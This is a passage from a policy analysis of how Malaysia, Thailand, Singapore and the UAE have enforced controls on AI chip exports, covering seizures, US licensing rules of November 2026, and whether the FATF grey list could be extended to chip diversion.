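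The permit borrows heavily from American rules. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) covers chips above a certain "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The directive's main threshold is 4,800, the same as the American one, which is the score of a chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, scores 4,992. An exporter must also attach a re-export licence from the country where the chips originated, which in effect means permission from the United States.

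The directive's legal basis is narrower than the announcement suggested. MITI said all exports of these chips needed a permit, but the directive relies on a clause that applies when an exporter knows, or has good reason to suspect, that the goods will support weapons of mass destruction. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* concluded that it "remains to be seen" whether Malaysia would act against exports to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

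Malaysia could remove that doubt by adding the chips to its Strategic Items List, since goods on the list need a permit whatever the buyer plans to do with them. MITI said in July 2025 that it was considering this, but a year later the chips apparently still weren't on the list. The WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), which records a notice Malaysia filed in July 2026, describes AI chips as "unlisted" goods.

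Malaysian customs officers have used the permit rule anyway. On 5 June 2026, nearly 11 months after it took effect, they opened a consignment at Kuala Lumpur's main airport and found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $13 million. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that the servers were declared as computer components and were bound for another Asian country. Re-exporting them would have required a permit under Malaysian law, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which gives the value in Singapore dollars.

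On 15 October officers stopped another 30 servers, worth about $12.2 million. Customs linked both shipments to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Customs treated the missing permit as a violation and made no public claim about weapons. That partly answers Baker McKenzie's question, although seizing servers is easier than securing a conviction.

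### Thailand's slower response

Thailand faced much the same pressure in July 2025. The draft American rule covered it too, and Trump threatened it with a 36% tariff, higher than Malaysia's. Yet Thailand did not follow Malaysia in introducing a chip permit.

The difference may have come more from the countries' laws than from their willingness to act. Malaysia had a 15-year-old statute with a catch-all clause that one official could invoke immediately, while Thailand was still building its licensing system. A Thai committee chaired by the commerce minister did not approve a framework for dual-use goods until November 2025, according to The Nation's *Commerce ministry launches 'licensing' scheme to control dual-use exports* (2025).

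In May 2026, press reports alleged that OBON, a Bangkok company connected to Thailand's national AI plans, had helped send Nvidia servers to Chinese companies including Alibaba. Alibaba denied any business relationship with OBON, according to Thairath. The Next Web (2026) reported that a Thai government spokesperson declined to comment and that the authorities had not said publicly whether they were cooperating with American investigators. Thailand's investment board has since joined the customs department in tightening checks on semiconductor shipments, according to The Nation.

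Thailand's first export licences for dual-use goods took effect on 30 July 2026, about 12 weeks after the reports. The government had approved the scheme six months before the reports came out, so it was not a response to them. KPMG's *New permit requirements for exports and re-exports of certain dual-use items* (2026) gives the purpose as meeting UN Security Council Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction. The licences cover only nuclear goods. A KPMG tax bulletin (2026) shows electronics and computers in separate categories.

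Washington may have weakened its own threats. By May 2026 it had planned or considered chip controls on Thailand three times without imposing them, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). That gave the Thai government some reason to doubt the next plan. The US began requiring licences for chips bound for Thailand in November, a little over six months after the reports about OBON.

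### The UAE's bargain and Singapore's tip-off

Washington offered the UAE chips in exchange for security promises. During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the UAE agreed to align its national security rules more closely with American ones, including protections against diversion. Six months later, the Commerce Department let G42, an Emirati AI company, buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if it met security and reporting requirements. The department did not detail those requirements in its announcement, so it is hard to judge how strict they are.

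The US then loosened its controls in July 2026, letting exporters send AI chips to the UAE without a licence (Hamamoto, 2026, *US Eases EAR Controls for the UAE*). But in November it restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries. The UAE was in one of those groups before the July change, so the easing may have survived only if that change removed the UAE from the group.

Conditions on future chip sales give a government a continuing reason to comply, because the US can refuse each new order. Licence-free sales remove many of those opportunities to refuse. The FATF played no visible part in this bargain. It had taken the UAE off the grey list 15 months before Trump's visit.

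Singapore's authorities acted with the least obvious prompting. Their investigation began with an anonymous tip, apparently not from a foreign government. But American interest was already intense. In late January 2025, a month before the first charges, the press reported that US officials were checking whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through Singapore.

Customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, up from 8.5% the year before, Tom's Hardware reports. Nvidia says most of those goods went elsewhere and few were bound for China. The figure still looked bad for a country that promotes itself as a well-regulated place to trade. Gerald Mako argues in a Fulcrum commentary, *The US-China AI Chip War*, that even the perception of Chinese-owned firms routing chips through Singapore could damage that reputation.

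### The crisis of November 2026

Malaysia's position on one importer changed within days in November 2026. On 10 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of Megaspeed, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" or formal foreign request. On 13 November his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again. According to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, two things had changed: Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a relationship with one of Megaspeed's key officers, and Malaysia was bracing for new American controls.

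Those controls took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exception for customers whose ultimate parent company is American. The US cited the risk of diversion.

The rule also covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Under May guidance from BIS (2026), the US export-control bureau, legitimate data centres could keep using the chips they had. The new rule gives those already above the threshold 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to keep serving these customers.

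A few days later the US put Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its Entity List. The order cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. About a week later, by 1 December, Malaysia had told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to host the seven firms, lease capacity to them or do business with them.

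Private companies reacted just as fast. Bankers told Teoh that lenders had stopped about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres and that they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, whose data-centre business has worked with Nvidia, lost an eighth of its market value in less than a week. According to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026), Nvidia told Dell, Super Micro and other partners to suspend deliveries of its AI servers.

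This is close to the process Morse describes for the grey list, in which banks punish a country to protect themselves, except that here the lenders were worried about chips. One Malaysian banker told Teoh that once the US investigates a company, "no lender will touch you".

A Malaysian minister would have good reason to worry at least as much about losing access to AI chips as about grey-listing. Malaysia approved 95.8 billion ringgit (about $23 billion) of data-centre investment in the first half of 2026, nearly 44% of all the investment it approved. Grey-listing would reduce capital inflows to an economy of Malaysia's size by about $5 billion over six months on Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate for emerging economies, or by about $15 billion on Kida and Paetzold's. These estimates aren't strictly comparable with the approved investment, much of which may never be spent.

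### What the governments say

Malaysian officials say they want to stop illegal re-exports but object to having to enforce an American policy without the means to do it. Johari told parliament on 1 December that his officials couldn't enforce the new rules without knowing who was importing the chips, and that Malaysia had asked Washington for the names. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that Malaysia would enforce export laws but would not accept conditions that kept Chinese firms from investing there, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

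Singapore's authorities made a similar complaint in November, saying they had "received limited information or assistance" from American counterparts during their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. Mako, too, thinks that many governments in the region lack capacity more than political will, because tracing a company's real owners through several layers of holding companies takes skilled staff.

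These complaints are partly fair. American suppliers and agencies hold many of the sales records, and Malaysia can't inspect buyers it doesn't know about. But Malaysia chose not to require a licence to import AI chips, and it doesn't make data centres disclose who uses them. It could collect much of this information itself, though doing so might drive away Chinese customers, who by industry estimates use about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

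Officials also prefer to present chip controls as meeting international commitments rather than obeying Washington. The 2025 statement from Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) stressed "multilaterally agreed commitments", and the country's notice to the WTO cites UN Security Council Resolution 1540. This framing makes the permit easier to defend at home and in Beijing, although the permit's thresholds closely follow American ones.

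### Which pressures mattered

The main cases compare as follows:

| Country | What came first | What the government did | Time between | Likely levers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, 2025 | US request, reported in March | Permit for AI chips | Under 4 months | Threat of chip licences, tariffs and sanctions |
| Malaysia, 2026 | US blacklists Megaspeed and six other firms | Order to 117 data-centre projects | About a week | Chip supply, data-centre investment |
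| Thailand, 2026 | Reports about OBON | Closer customs and investment checks | Unclear | Reputation, threat of chip licences |
| UAE, 2025 | Talks over access to chips | Security promises | Part of the same deal | Access to chips |
| Singapore, 2025 | Anonymous tip | Criminal charges | Unclear | Reputation, its own fraud law |

Malaysia's permit statement, its directive and its notice to the WTO do not mention the FATF, and the purpose that KPMG reports for Thailand's licences is unrelated to it. Governments seldom list all their motives, so this is only weak evidence that the FATF did not prompt the controls. But the FATF was evaluating Malaysia when the permit came out, so officials had an obvious occasion to mention the evaluation if they thought chip controls would help with it.

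Trade is harder to separate from the other levers. Malaysia and the US signed a trade agreement in October 2025. *Courting the "compute neutrals"*, by Seer and Tseng, explains that some of its clauses are meant to stop Malaysia from harming essential American interests. The agreement can't have caused the permit, which came three months earlier, but the two governments were negotiating throughout.

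Four countries are too few to rank these pressures. Malaysia faced a draft chip rule, a tariff threat and the possibility of sanctions within about two weeks, so nobody can say which mattered most. Thailand faced a similar mixture and did much less, which suggests that a government's existing laws and staff can matter as much as the pressure on it. The FATF has never pressed a transit country about chips, so although these cases show that governments can act without FATF pressure, they aren't evidence that it would fail.

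### Whether less is getting through

There is not yet clear evidence that better rules have reduced diversion. The two Malaysian seizures were worth about $25 million together, nearly twice the value of all the shipments C4ADS traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia over three years. They show that customs can now catch large consignments, but also that at least one group was still using Malaysia 15 months after the permit requirement began. The $25 million is about 5% of the value that allegedly went to China through the Super Micro channel in three weeks.

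Import figures alone can't show how many restricted chips are diverted through Malaysia. A useful check would compare the number of restricted chips entering the country with the number running in its data centres plus the number that left with permits. Any large gap would need explaining. Malaysia can't yet make this comparison because it lacks complete records of who buys the chips. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reported in November that the government would review past shipments with help from customs and other agencies. That review might provide a first estimate.

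The dates in the reports about Thailand don't support the idea that smugglers moved there after Malaysia tightened its rules. The alleged surge of servers to China through the Super Micro channel took place in April and May 2025, about two months before Malaysia introduced its permit. Traders were probably using several countries at once, which would also make it easy for them to switch.

The US government seems to expect some traders to switch countries, since its November rule covers five, including Indonesia and Brazil. That leaves traders with fewer alternatives than a rule for Malaysia alone would. The rule does not cover India, where C4ADS also traced shipments.

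Chinese companies can also use the chips without moving them to China. According to Seer and Tseng, Chinese engineers brought about 4.8 petabytes of data to Malaysia in March 2025, rented Nvidia-powered servers to train AI models on it, and then went home. Malaysia's export permit requirement doesn't prevent this, because the servers never leave the country. If the requirement has led some buyers to rent chips instead of smuggling them, seizures could fall without any drop in Chinese companies' use of the chips.

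## Whether FATF members could extend the grey list to chip diversion

The FATF's members could add export controls to its standards if they all agreed. They would not have to amend a treaty, because the FATF has no founding treaty and its Recommendations are not legally binding, as the commentary *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012-2020* points out. Members have widened its remit three times since 1989. But China and Hong Kong are members, and the long failure to list Russia suggests that China and Hong Kong could block a change they disliked.

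Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal to use the grey list against chip diversion. An early study of the trade, Harithas (2024) in *Chip Export Control*, traces the chips from purchase to transshipment and treats diversion as a problem of export-control compliance. The best guide to how the FATF would respond is how it has handled similar demands.

### How the remit grew

The G7 created the FATF to deal with drug money, and its 40 Recommendations appeared a year later. Since then, it has taken on three large new subjects:

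| Subject | What prompted it | Outside backing | Standard adopted | First ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist financing | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | UN Security Council Resolution 1373 (2001) | October 2001 | 2005 |
| Proliferation financing | Nuclear programmes in North Korea and Iran | Resolutions 1718 and 1737 (2006) | February 2012 | 2014 |
| Virtual assets, mainly cryptocurrencies | Growing criminal use | G20 finance ministers (2018) | October 2018 and June 2019 | 2020 |

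The FATF agreed its terrorist-financing rules only seven weeks after the September 11 attacks. All 31 members at the time sent representatives to an emergency meeting in Washington, according to *FATF cracks down on terrorist financing* (2001), a notice from the Bahamas' financial-services board (BFSB). The Security Council had already ordered every country to make terrorist financing a crime and freeze terrorists' assets, so the FATF was mostly turning an existing duty into detailed instructions. Even so, its evaluators didn't start rating countries on the new rules for almost four years.

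The FATF took longer to act on proliferation financing. The Security Council imposed financial sanctions on North Korea and Iran in 2006. The FATF studied the problem and issued guidance before adding the sanctions to its Recommendations in 2012, and it first rated countries' compliance in 2014, eight years after the UN resolutions.

The FATF moved faster on cryptocurrencies, although it had been studying them since 2014. In 2018 the G20's finance ministers asked it to clarify how its standards applied to cryptocurrencies. The FATF changed the standards that October and added detailed rules the following June. By 2020 it had begun to rate countries' compliance. China had little reason to object, since it had shut its own cryptocurrency exchanges in 2017.

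China had also voted for all three UN resolutions in the table. None of these changes required a member to help enforce trade restrictions that another member had imposed on it. The FATF still tends to follow the UN. In June 2026, for example, it changed Recommendation 6, on terrorism sanctions, to include humanitarian exemptions contained in two Security Council resolutions, the older from 2022.

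A new standard could have a large effect if members agreed on one. After the terrorist attacks of 2015, the FATF tightened its rules on people who travel abroad to fight, and at least 47 countries passed new laws. It also checked whether nearly 200 jurisdictions had made terrorist financing a crime and could freeze terrorists' assets, and 96 countries then passed laws to fix the gaps. Both figures come from the FATF's own anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), so they are probably a flattering selection. But few other bodies could get so many parliaments to act on chip diversion.

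### Why China's agreement matters

The FATF plenary decides by consensus, according to the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), which means a majority cannot simply outvote China. Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and India are also members, so several of the governments that a chip standard would put under pressure would help decide whether to adopt it.

Consensus at the FATF does not always require every member to agree. In February 2018, according to press reports, China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections to grey-listing Pakistan, a close partner of China, and the FATF went ahead even though Turkey still objected. But Pakistan's listing concerned terrorist financing, under standards that China had already endorsed. A listing over AI chips would threaten China's own chip supply, and Hong Kong would probably object as well.

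The FATF's mandate lets it respond to threats identified by the Security Council, the G20 "and the FATF itself", so a chip standard would not need UN backing, though such backing is customary. But the FATF is also supposed to take on new tasks only where it has something particular to add, and to avoid duplicating other organisations' work. Opponents could point out that a UN committee already monitors export controls under Resolution 1540, and that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries, coordinates controls on dual-use goods. Supporters could reply that the FATF would add a focus on payments, citing the statement in its own history that "every movement of goods has an associated financial transaction".

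A FATF president who favoured extending the grey list to chip diversion couldn't do it alone, because the plenary has to approve a president's priorities. Giles Thomson of Britain began a two-year term as president in July 2026. His priorities are fraud, better use of the risk-based approach (putting most effort where the danger is greatest) and information sharing. The vice-president is from India, one of the countries through which C4ADS traced chip shipments.

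### The attempts to list Russia

Russia is the best test of whether the FATF would use its lists in a dispute between major powers. Ukraine first asked the FATF to blacklist Russia in April 2022. It has held 14 regular plenaries since then, and Russia is on neither list.

The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, strongly condemning its war against Ukraine. Russia can no longer attend meetings, hold leadership positions or influence policy, though it still has to follow the FATF's standards (O'Donoghue, 2025, *FATF explains why it has not blacklisted Russia*). Since Russia was not there to block its own listing, other members must have blocked it.

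Russia appears to have worked hard to persuade FATF members not to list it. Before the June 2023 plenary, it privately threatened to disrupt defence and energy deals with India and other countries unless they helped to prevent a listing, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Japan Times (2023). The report drew on documents and on officials in NATO countries. The Ministry of Finance of Ukraine's *Ministry of Finance urges the FATF to blacklist russia* adds that Russia sought support from China and Saudi Arabia by citing the need to protect trade. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but its account is consistent with Bloomberg's. After the plenary, the Ukrainian ministry acknowledged that consensus was hard to reach across such a broad membership.

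Ukraine tried again in October 2024 with a dossier largely on matters the FATF covers. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Anti-money laundering watchdog refuses to blacklist Russia* (2024), the dossier described Russia's dealings with North Korea and Iran, its funding of the Wagner mercenary group, the use of cryptocurrencies to pay for terrorism, and the laundering of money from stolen Ukrainian grain and minerals. Members could not agree, according to sources familiar with the meeting cited in Vinokurov's *Russia not added to FATF's "blacklist" again* (2024).

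Sources told Reuters that China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had rejected the proposal to blacklist Russia, according to Comsure's repost of the story, *Russia FATF's 'blacklisting' rejected by China, India and others* (2024). Two of the sources also named Brazil. One source said that members had only postponed the proposal to gather more evidence, but two years later the postponement looks much like a refusal.

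The FATF's official explanation is more technical. Elisa de Anda Madrazo, then its president, told reporters in February 2025 that suspension and listing were "independent processes" and that a listing follows from faults in a country's financial system. The distinction is reasonable, and Russia's last evaluation, in 2019, had gone fairly well. But members can also nominate a country for listing over a serious risk, outside the ordinary evaluations. The technical and political explanations are probably both partly true.

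A chip hub such as Malaysia would be an easier target than Russia in one respect, because it can't threaten to cut off India's oil or weapons. In most other ways, it would be harder. Ukraine could point to Russia's breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea, which the FATF's rules already cover, and the FATF had condemned Russia's conduct. An American complaint about chips would concern national export rules that the FATF has expressly excluded from its standards. China would also have more at stake than it did over Russia.

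Russia's suspension from FATF shows that members can agree on a political step in extreme circumstances. Russia lost influence, but the suspension didn't require banks to treat Russian business differently, so members that trade with Russia could accept it much more easily than a listing.

### A new standard on strategic goods

The most ambitious option is a new Recommendation that would require every country to control exports of sensitive goods, including AI chips. Evaluators would rate countries on it, and a bad rating would count towards grey-listing. This would directly close the main gap in the current rules. It would also require the FATF to judge customs inspections and technical specifications, but its secretariat had only about 50 staff in 2019, chosen mainly for their knowledge of policing, financial intelligence and law.

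Even if China agreed, such a standard would take years to work. If members adopted it in 2027 and took as long to start rating countries on it as they did for the three earlier subjects, the first ratings would come between about 2028 and 2031. Listing a country usually takes another year and a half, and one weak rating among 40 wouldn't be enough to put it on the list.

A smaller change with a better precedent would be for members to add export-control offences to the crimes whose proceeds every country must treat as criminal money, as the FATF did with tax crimes in 2012. Banks would then have to report suspected proceeds of illegal exports, and prosecutors could bring laundering charges without first proving fraud.

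China might object less to this version, because it has its own export-control law and restricts exports of rare earths. A neutrally worded rule would help it pursue traders who smuggle them. But Chinese officials would surely notice that American prosecutors could use the same rule against people who supply Chinese AI companies. The rule would also do little in a country that doesn't restrict chip exports. It could be used in Malaysia, which requires a permit for them, but would be little help in Thailand, where the licences are for nuclear goods.

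Neither version looks likely soon. The *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026) made fraud and the risk-based approach the main priorities, and the announcement did not mention export controls. Ministers next meet in 2028.

### Fuller use of the existing rules

Members could instead make more use of the rules on fraud, smuggling and trade-based laundering, much as Singapore's prosecutors have used fraud law. This approach wouldn't require them to settle whether American export controls deserve international support.

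The FATF could start with a study of how criminals launder money through high-value electronics. Its past studies have covered subjects as varied as football clubs and human trafficking, so the topic would not be unusual. Such studies describe real cases and give banks warning signs, and the 2014 study on cryptocurrencies led to guidance and eventually to a standard. The FATF's June 2025 study even lists the Global Export Control Coalition, the group of countries that coordinates restrictions on Russia, among its abbreviations. The plenary approves these studies too, so China could weaken the wording or keep chips out altogether.

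The FATF's current emphasis on fraud gives members another way to argue for covering chip diversion. In April 2026 ministers promised to deepen understanding of fraud "in all its forms", including the misuse of companies. They mainly had in mind scam centres that defraud ordinary people, but the wording is broad enough to cover a front company that deceives Dell about who will use its servers.

Some steps wouldn't need consensus. Before evaluators visit a country, the FATF invites other governments to describe how well that country has cooperated with them. The United States could report, for example, that a diversion hub had refused to hand over bank records in a fraud case involving servers. Governments can also include the chip trade in their own assessments of money-laundering risk and share what they know about it with banks.

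Fuller use of these rules is the most practical way to involve the FATF, but it would put only slight pressure on governments. An evaluator who found that police had ignored a large server fraud might criticise them in the report and lower one effectiveness rating. Neither Malaysia nor Singapore is close enough to the listing thresholds for that to matter much. The approach would mainly help a government that already wanted to act.

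### Separate American or European lists

Governments that can't persuade the FATF can act alone, as the European Union did with Russia. On 3 December 2025, nearly three years after the FATF suspended Russia, the European Commission added the country to the EU's own list of high-risk countries. *EU Adds Russia to AML Watchlist* (2025) described the decision as a departure from the FATF's policies. To make it, the Commission had to create a new category for countries that the FATF had suspended but not listed.

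The European Commission still justified the decision on grounds of financial crime. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1675* (2025) gives three main reasons: Russia's financial intelligence unit isn't independent, information about company owners has become harder to get, and the rules on cryptocurrencies are inadequate. The memorandum also raises Russia's cooperation with North Korea, but says the current directive gives no legal basis for acting on proliferation financing, though this will change in July 2027.

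A chip hub would be hard to list on these terms. The Commission could find fault with Singapore's unverified company register, but it would have to explain why that register was a threat to Europe when FATF evaluators had just given Singapore mostly good ratings. The new powers on proliferation financing wouldn't help much if the chips were going to ordinary Chinese companies.

The United States has a more flexible tool in section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets the Treasury declare a country, a bank or a type of transaction a "primary money laundering concern". The Treasury can then order American banks to collect more information or, at the extreme, to stop providing correspondent accounts. American law treats smuggling goods out of the country as a crime whose proceeds can be laundered, so a section 311 finding could be tied to chip diversion much more easily than an FATF listing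 could.

Such a finding can work quickly. In February 2018 the Treasury proposed to cut off ABLV, a large Latvian bank that it accused of laundering money and helping North Korea. Depositors withdrew their money, and within two weeks the European Central Bank declared the bank failing or likely to fail. A bank in Malaysia or Singapore would have reason to fear a similar run if the Treasury named it for handling payments for diverted servers.

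The Treasury would need evidence that the bank or the transactions posed a real money-laundering problem, and a target can challenge the measure in an American court. The measure also risks harming innocent depositors. To stop chip diversion, though, naming one bank makes more sense than grey-listing a whole country. Washington may not need to name a bank at all, because lenders in Malaysia pulled back from data centres in November 2026 after American action against chip companies.

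Separate lists therefore avoid China's veto, but they lack the broad backing that makes the FATF useful. A grey-listing comes from about 40 members, including some friendly to the listed country, so a government can accept its demands without seeming to obey Washington. Malaysian officials already prefer to present chip controls as meeting international commitments, which they couldn't do if they were responding to a US Treasury finding.

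### If China had joined an agreement on AI

FATF members would be much more likely to extend the grey list to chip diversion if chip controls rested on an international agreement that China had joined. The FATF could then say it was helping countries keep a shared commitment, as it did with terrorism and nuclear weapons. A Security Council resolution would be the firmest basis, since resolutions can bind every UN member. A request from the G20 might be enough, as it was for cryptocurrencies.

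An AI treaty would also fit FATF's existing rules. Recommendation 36 already lists four UN conventions that countries should join, on drug trafficking, organised crime, corruption and terrorist financing. Members could add the AI treaty to this list and make serious breaches of it a predicate offence for money laundering. If companies that broke the treaty were named under it, countries could freeze their assets much as they do under Recommendation 7.

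China would be very unlikely to sign an agreement that kept advanced chips out of China. It might agree to keep them from terrorist groups, or to register large data centres and report what happens to their hardware. A shipment from Malaysia to a registered Chinese data centre could then comply with the agreement but still break American law. The FATF would be enforcing the agreement, which might not cover the diversion that worries the US government today.

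An agreement that replaced the American controls would avoid this conflict. If the United States allowed sales to registered Chinese data centres, the remaining smuggling would involve buyers that both the American and Chinese governments wanted to stop, and transit countries would no longer have to choose between them. FATF pressure could then be very useful, but it would still be slow. After its rules gained outside backing, the FATF took about four years to publish the first ratings on terrorist financing, eight on proliferation financing and two on cryptocurrencies. An agreement reached in 2028 might therefore produce its first FATF ratings between 2030 and 2036.

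### The case against trying

Even if the United States could force the FATF to extend the grey list to chip diversion, doing so might damage the FATF. The grey list works partly because banks and regulators in rival countries accept the same list. When the FATF (2019) gave ministers a larger role in its work, it said it wanted to remain "a technical body". If China, India and Malaysia came to see the list as a tool of American trade policy, their regulators might stop asking banks to take it into account. Grey-listing would then put less pressure on countries, including those listed over terrorist financing.

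China could also become less cooperative. The FATF depends on members to exchange evidence, lend experts and accept criticism from one another. Investigators of online fraud also often need help from Chinese police. A weak rule on chips would not be worth losing some of that help.

Defenders of a wider role could answer that the FATF is already political. It suspended Russia over the war in Ukraine, and critics have long complained that it treats developing countries more harshly than rich ones. Refusing to act can also damage its reputation. The market strategist Timothy Ash told The Kyiv Independent that blacklisting Russia "should have been a slam dunk". Tom Keatinge, a financial-crime specialist at the British think tank RUSI, called the body "fractured" over geopolitics and urged the US and the EU to press harder with their own sanctions.

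These replies show that politics already influences the FATF, but they don't make chips a good reason to involve it further in politics. Russia's dealings with North Korea broke rules that the whole Security Council had once approved. American chip controls have no such support, and Washington changed them at least twice between July and November 2026. An FATF standard tied to those controls would have been out of date before evaluators could use it.

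A new standard would also burden countries that have nothing to do with the trade. The FATF and its regional bodies evaluate about 200 jurisdictions, and probably only a few dozen handle AI servers in large numbers. Papua New Guinea, which is already on the grey list, has few trained officials, and some of them would have to spend time showing that the country had no serious problem with chip diversion. The risk-based approach would let such countries do less, but they would still have to assess the risk and explain their conclusions to evaluators.

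Grey-listing would do the most harm to ordinary people in the listed countries, such as families who rely on money from abroad. The FATF has recently been trying to limit this kind of harm. It strengthened Recommendation 1 to support access to banking, and in June 2026 it gave observer status to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and regulators from 83 developing economies.

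Using the grey list against chip diversion would work against that effort, especially in Vietnam, which is poorer than Malaysia or Singapore and already listed. A furniture maker there could face slower payments because a trader in another city resold some servers. The American order of November 2026 named seven companies and posed little risk to unrelated businesses like this one.
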